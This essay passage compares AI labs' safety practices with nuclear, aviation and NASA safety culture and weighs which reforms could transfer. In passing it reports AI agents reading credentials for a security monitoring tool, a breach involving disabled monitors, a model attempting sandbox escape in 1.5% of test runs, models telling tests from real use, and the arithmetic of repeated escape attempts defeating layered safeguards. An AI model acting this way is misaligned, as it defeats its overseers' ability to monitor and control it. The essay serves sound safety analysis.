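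METR now works with both companies, so it can compare them and notice when one gives it less access than the other. It also depends on both companies to keep inviting it back. NRC inspectors can enter a nuclear plant even if the owner disliked their last report, but neither company's assessors have a similar right.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to start in early December 2026, so its report cannot appear before 2027. The two organisations also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks early that year. OpenAI has said it will then share how its test results influence its decisions to release a model.

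## How far the older lessons apply to AI labs

Two of OpenAI's 2026 reforms, safety cases and outside assessors, came from industries that had used them for decades. Some critics want AI labs to borrow much more from nuclear plants and airlines. Others doubt that these methods would help much, because AI models are so unlike reactors or aircraft. People were already having this argument when few AI systems could do serious harm.

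### Early comparisons, 2018 to 2023

In 2018 Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, concluded from the Berkeley studies that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot work as a high-reliability organisation. His example was face recognition. At 15 public events in Wales it helped the police catch 234 wanted people, but it also gave 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers could cope with that if they had time to check each alarm, but not if a body camera gave the alarm while they faced someone who might be armed. By the same standard, OpenAI should not have run its tests of July 2026, because its staff struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced.

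Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for complacency and overconfidence, and to halt the work if they found any. People would then have to trust the monitor more than they trust themselves. That is harder now that OpenAI's agents have read the credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, raised an objection in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022). AI researchers keep doing new things and their mistakes may not show for a long time, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew does roughly the same thing every day and a mistake usually causes an accident quickly. Arnold thought the design of new aircraft or research on dangerous germs might be a better comparison, but he had not found studies of either. He had also read that one hospital programme reduced serious safety events to zero over nine years.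 He doubted the zero, but later used nine years, which is most of OpenAI's existence, as a rough minimum for how long an organisation might need to become reliable.

The biodefence laboratories provide part of the comparison he was looking for, and they support his objection. Dugway shipped live anthrax for 11 years because nothing in its daily work revealed the mistake. But a customer discovered the mistake by testing a sample, so outside checks can partly make up for slow feedback.

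David Manheim, a policy researcher, added in 2023 that most safety cultures rest on routines, such as checklists and drills, and on agreement about the dangers, and that AI had neither. A pilot also shares the danger with the passengers, whereas the worst risks from AI are rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on people outside the lab. Manheim still thought a safety culture was possible. He hoped that risk analysis, audits and red-teaming (in which friendly testers attack a system) could serve some of the same purposes as routines, although he expected audits to help most where people already cared about safety.

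### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned around the start of October 2026. His essay in The Atlantic is titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, and Mowshowitz quotes it at length. Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Before they build much more capable models, he also wants them to develop new science to make sure that models act safely when nobody is watching.

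David Robinson explained what he meant by redundancy in a WBOI interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). A tired aircraft mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other safeguards will catch the mistake. He thinks AI labs don't yet have safeguards like these, and that governments could require them.

In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague who, as far as he knew, had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. The company could change this quickly. An engineer from the submarine safety programme, for example, might have asked who was responsible for reconsidering the tests after staff saw models on the internet in May. But hiring such people isn't enough. All four operators on shift during the Three Mile Island accident had trained in the nuclear navy. A lab would also have to give its new experts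 the authority to refuse, as Rickover had.

Robinson is a better witness on how much time people had for safety work than on whether a particular technical safeguard is good enough. He oversaw the reports on 12 major launches, but Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is not a programmer or data scientist, and that his team explained the models to the public. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators.

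### The case that AI is not so different

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety for it. Like Leveson, they treat safety as a property of a whole system and not of its parts. A benchmark, or standard test of a model's performance, measures only one part. They write that when Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX, the company told regulators that the software had already worked on a military tanker. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. A lab makes a similar mistake if it tests a model alone for an hour and then lets hundreds of copies work together for a week.

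The July breach supports their view. The outcome depended on the model, the sandbox, the disabled monitors and the on-call staff who let the test continue, and testing any one of these alone would have missed how they interacted. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, clear records of who is responsible for what, and rewards for "curmudgeons", the habitual critics who ask awkward questions. They criticise predictions of an AI catastrophe as a distraction from actual systems, so their case for borrowing from older industries doesn't depend on believing that AI could escape human control.

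### Testing the four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are already at work in AI labs: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Their evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The lesson about production pressure is the best supported, though not by the works cited for it. Four works are cited for the claim that the burden of proof has shifted exactly as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution must now make the case. Three of them date from between 2014 and 2018, before OpenAI had a product to sell, so they could contain predictions of a race between AI companies but not evidence of one. The shorter testing times at OpenAI are better evidence. Against the claim, Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2025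 without proof that their models were dangerous, which is the reverse of what NASA did in 1986.

Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence of false assurance, in which staff relax because earlier models have done no harm. The breach proves that a sandbox failed, but not that staff had relaxed for that reason. A launch document in which a lab used the previous model's clean record to argue that the new one was safe would be much stronger evidence.

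Their evidence for what Vaughan calls structural secrecy is a series of public resignations. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) describes Jan Leike's. But Leike's complaint was about priorities. Managers knew what his team wanted and refused it, so the reporting lines had hidden nothing from them. Tech Brew (2026) includes the example of Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. The July breach fits structural secrecy better, because three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem beforehand, although nobody has published what each group told the others.

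Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four, but they also call AI governance "embryonic", and oversight that has barely begun cannot have eroded much. The FAA's independence from Boeing weakened over decades, while AI labs test their own models because hardly anyone else has ever done so. The results look similar but need different remedies. In 2019 the FAA could take back a power it had delegated to Boeing, whereas a government that wants to certify AI models would first have to create that power.

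They also write that the mechanisms appeared separately in the older cases but appear together in AI labs. That is wrong about *Challenger*. NASA had a crowded launch schedule, trusted its past flights, lost warnings between levels of management and had safety offices that reported to the managers they checked.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence fits normalisation of deviance but does not prove it, and that it also fits companies learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling the two apart by looking at when a lab's safety policies change. The policies should change after new information about danger if the lab is learning, and loosen after moves by competitors if deviance is becoming normal.

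On this test the record so far is mixed. Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, and OpenAI's clause of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival has lower standards. But OpenAI's safety cases followed the incidents of 2026. Dates alone will not show what prompted a change, because competitors act so often. If rivals released a major model once a month on average, at random times, any given policy change would have a 63% chance of coming within 30 days after a release. Researchers would need to study the reasons for each change as well as its date.

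### What the older industries did not face

Arnold's point about slow feedback was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Failures this common are easy to study. A lab would need about 3,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved the rate. The equivalent test of airlines' crew training would take tens of millions of flights.

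AI labs can therefore test a reform faster than an airline can when the misbehaviour is frequent and visible. The same tests reveal little about rare disasters, or about what a model does when it can tell a test from real use. OpenAI has already met a milder form of the second problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model trained to work for long periods failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed.

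The labs also lack a settled standard to inspect against. A submarine inspector knows how strong a weld must be and which test to use, but nobody yet knows what test result would show that a model will behave well without supervision. Robinson agrees, and told the journalist Ezra Klein that giving models the right goals is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, because nobody knows how to do it. A lab could therefore complete a safety case and get every signature while still guessing how its model will behave without supervision.

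Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their analogy. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but it is often unclear whether an odd result from an AI model is a warning or normal behaviour. They think this uncertainty makes the danger worse. It also makes normalisation of deviance harder to recognise, because the term assumes there is a design standard to deviate from.

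Another difference affects Robinson's proposal more directly. Layers of defence work well against random failures, such as a corroded pipe, but an AI agent can look for gaps and keep trying. Suppose a set of safeguards stops all but 1 in 1,000 attempts to escape. An agent that makes 2,000 different attempts has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Redundancy is still worth having, especially if one layer raises the alarm after a few failed attempts. But the labs may have as much to learn from banks and intelligence agencies, which have long had to guard against dishonest employees, as from airports.

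Finally, borrowed routines can become what Kroll and colleagues call "symbolic compliance", in which people carry out the steps of risk management as an end in themselves. They count some AI audits and documentation among the rituals that nobody has shown to work. When Ontario made a surgical checklist compulsory, hospitals reported almost perfect use of it, but deaths hardly changed. Robinson's own reports may be another example. Mowshowitz thought the one for GPT-6 Astra revealed alarming problems to anyone who read it carefully, but OpenAI released the model, at first to selected customers. Public reports can at least let outsiders see what risks a lab has decided to accept, which the people living near Davis-Besse could not do.

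### The dispute over gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach to learning about safety iterative deployment. It releases each model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards before releasing the next one. Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI had once expected a sudden leap to dangerous AI, and it held back an early model, GPT-2, because it feared misuse. It later expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

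Robinson thinks trial and error worked well for chatbots. It works less well for agents that act in the world, because the errors the company learns from can now harm people who never used its products. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

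Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replied that he regretted having helped to spread the phrase. He thought it might have made sense briefly, around the time of GPT-3. He still believes that some lessons can come only from experience, but he objects to releasing a product with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up sales without teaching anyone anything. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him he had nothing to regret, arguing that if AI has now become too dangerous to develop much further, people will have learned this thanks to gradual release.

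Roon's defence is reasonable only if small failures come before large ones and the company responds to them. When OpenAI's long-running model caused incidents in internal use, the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and found that models which did better on the tests also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI said the experience confirmed the value of iterative deployment. This supports cautious trials inside a company, though it is OpenAI's own account and offers little evidence about releasing a model to the public.

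The same company let its tests continue after staff saw models on the internet in May 2026. Gradual release could not have prevented what followed, because the model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. NASA also learned by flying, but it took each damaged orbiter's return as evidence that foam damage was survivable. Frequent feedback helps only if somebody has the authority to stop the work and is willing to treat a near miss as a warning.

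Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism. He wrote that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI, and that practices that had been adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Robinson dates the change similarly, while Mowshowitz and Brundage think the labs should have started on safety engineering long before. The absence of a disaster with earlier models only weakly supports Achiam and Robinson, because a short period without one is little evidence that the earlier practices were adequate.

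Mowshowitz regards Robinson's proposals as necessary but insufficient. He argues that OpenAI needed careful engineering six months ago, and that such engineering will not control systems far more intelligent than people. He thinks Anthropic's safety culture is much better than OpenAI's but still inadequate, partly because some Anthropic staff trust that good operations will be enough. His evidence on culture comes largely from his own conversations, and nobody can test his claim about far more intelligent systems before they exist. Still, he and Robinson disagree less than he suggests, since Robinson also wants new science before labs build much more capable models. If they are right that new science is needed, a lab could pass every inspection required of a nuclear plant and still be unsafe.

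Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He said that if the labs' experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and pointed to the civil and criminal penalties that companies already face. Those penalties give companies a reason to be careful, but BP and Boeing both had further serious accidents after prosecutors acted against them. Nvidia also sells most of the chips that the labs use, so it would lose money if they slowed down.

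### Which reforms could work in an AI lab

Each of the older reforms depended on conditions that its founders often took for granted. AI labs meet some of them.

| Reform | What it needs to work | Whether AI labs meet the condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent veto | Someone who sees all the evidence, applies a clear standard and loses nothing if a model is late | No. Chief executives have the main say, and there are few clear standards |
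| Confidential reporting | A recipient who cannot punish the reporter, and rules that state in advance what they protect | No. Small teams make reporters easy to identify, and OpenAI's staff cannot be sure what is safe to say |
| Peer inspection | Companies that suffer from each other's accidents and can let rivals see their work | Partly. A disaster would hurt every lab, but visitors from rivals would see valuable secrets |
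| Outside accident investigator | Good records, the power to demand them and the freedom to publish | Partly. The records are detailed, but safety researchers need the lab's permission to see them |
| Production cap | Something to count, and a regulator with the power to limit it | Partly. Officials could count computing power, but no American regulator can cap it |
| Protected dissent | A written objection, a written answer and a route past the managers who want to proceed | Partly. OpenAI forbids retaliation, but three dismissals have made staff doubt the protection |

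A veto is the hardest of these to transfer, even though a lab's board could create one in a day. The person who holds it has to know when there is something to stop. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft did not know this in 2022, when Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India without its approval. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, adds that OpenAI's directors later found that Altman had not been open with them about several matters, including a breach of the joint board's procedures. The person with the veto also needs a standard to apply, because an official who refuses a model on judgement alone is easier to overrule than SUBSAFE's technical authority, which can refuse to waive a rule about welds. A lab could begin with the rules it can already write precisely, such as a ban on testing a model's hacking ability without a working monitor.

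Barkett and colleagues propose a related rule for staged releases. The lab should need positive evidence of safety to move to the next stage, and whoever can halt the release should not be the person responsible for shipping it. If the release moves forward by default and halting it requires proof of failure, anyone who wants to halt it faces the same burden of proof as Thiokol's engineers did.

Barkett and colleagues want a confidential reporting system for AI like the one NASA runs for aviation. Removing the reporter's name protects a pilot because there are so many pilots, but it does little for a researcher if only ten people know about the experiment. A central body could reduce this problem by combining reports from several labs before publishing anything. It would also need clear rules about trade secrets, since a law against retaliation does not help someone whose employer says it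 punished them for leaking.

Peer inspection posed less commercial risk to American electricity companies in 1979 than it would to AI labs. Most of those companies had a monopoly in their own area, so a visiting engineer could not use what he saw to win the host's customers. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things that were very valuable to Google. An organisation such as METR, which works with several labs and competes with none, could make the visits instead. But METR's findings are not backed by peer pressure and insurance premiums, as INPO's grades are.

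AI labs are technically better prepared for an outside investigator than for any other reform. OpenAI had records of the messages its agents exchanged during the July breach, and few accident investigators have had so complete an account. Barkett and colleagues recommend the National Transportation Safety Board as a model because it is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. METR and Redwood Research saw OpenAI's records only because the company agreed. California's attorney general can use the courts to demand documents, but his aim is to prove that OpenAI broke the law, which gives employees a reason to say little. An investigator whose aim was to find causes might get franker answers about what the on-call staff were thinking in June.

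Regulators would find a production cap harder to design for AI than for aircraft. The FAA could count aircraft leaving a factory. A cap on public releases would not cover models that a lab uses internally. Officials could limit the computing power used in a training run, but engineers keep getting more from the same computers, so the limit would loosen every year unless officials lowered it. The labs' own pauses resemble a cap, except that each lab decides when its pause ends.

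Protecting staff who dissent is less expensive, and labs could copy NASA's process, which lets staff take written objections up to the administrator. Barkett and colleagues want labs to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up through someone who is not under pressure to release the product.

OpenAI's handling of the three dismissed researchers has damaged its protection of dissent. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Achiam replied that researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging so drastic a step, and that the company had not explained enough. OpenAI could describe the kind of information without revealing the secrets.

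### Launches, turnover and expertise

Fast product cycles would hamper all six reforms. Robinson oversaw the reports on 12 launches in at most three and a half years, an average of at least one every three and a half months. INPO inspected each nuclear plant about every 17 months and usually found the same reactor as last time. A lab launching models at the rate Robinson saw would release almost five between such visits. Even a six-week assessment, like the one Transluce planned, would take up about 40% of the time between two launches. Inspectors can time their visits to events instead, such as the start of a large training run, but then the lab must wait for them each time, and its managers will feel the delay.

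Staff turnover causes a different problem. Engineers at Naval Reactors often stayed with a system for years, but Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. This is partly because the company has hired so many people, but many of those who knew its early safety work have also left. Fortune (2024) lists eight researchers who left, including John Schulman, one of the founders. Mint reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, has since left. BP's consultants found at Texas City that people who expect to move on in two years have less reason to fix a problem that will appear in three.

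Mobility also has a benefit that the nuclear navy lacked. A researcher who can easily find another job risks less by resigning and speaking in public, and much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's culture comes from people who did so. But a critic who resigns is no longer there when decisions are made. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of approach, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. A lab could keep more of its critics and institutional memory by giving long-term safety posts the same pay and standing as its best research jobs.

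The third obstacle is that the expertise needed to assess the most advanced models is concentrated in a few companies. This would remain true even if the labs slowed down and their staff stayed. Barkett and colleagues point out that people gain this expertise mainly by building the models, so the gap between these companies and outsiders grows each year. Aviation has a milder form of this problem, because the FAA relied on Boeing's own engineers for much of its checking. But the FAA had published standards and the legal power to refuse a certificate.

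Governments could hire more experts, but they would have to compete with the labs' salaries, and someone who leaves a lab may soon be out of date. Long secondments would help keep expertise current but would make the experts somewhat less independent. But outsiders can be useful without matching the labs' knowledge. Dugway's customer and Hugging Face both noticed that something was wrong, and neither needed more expertise than Dugway or OpenAI to do so.
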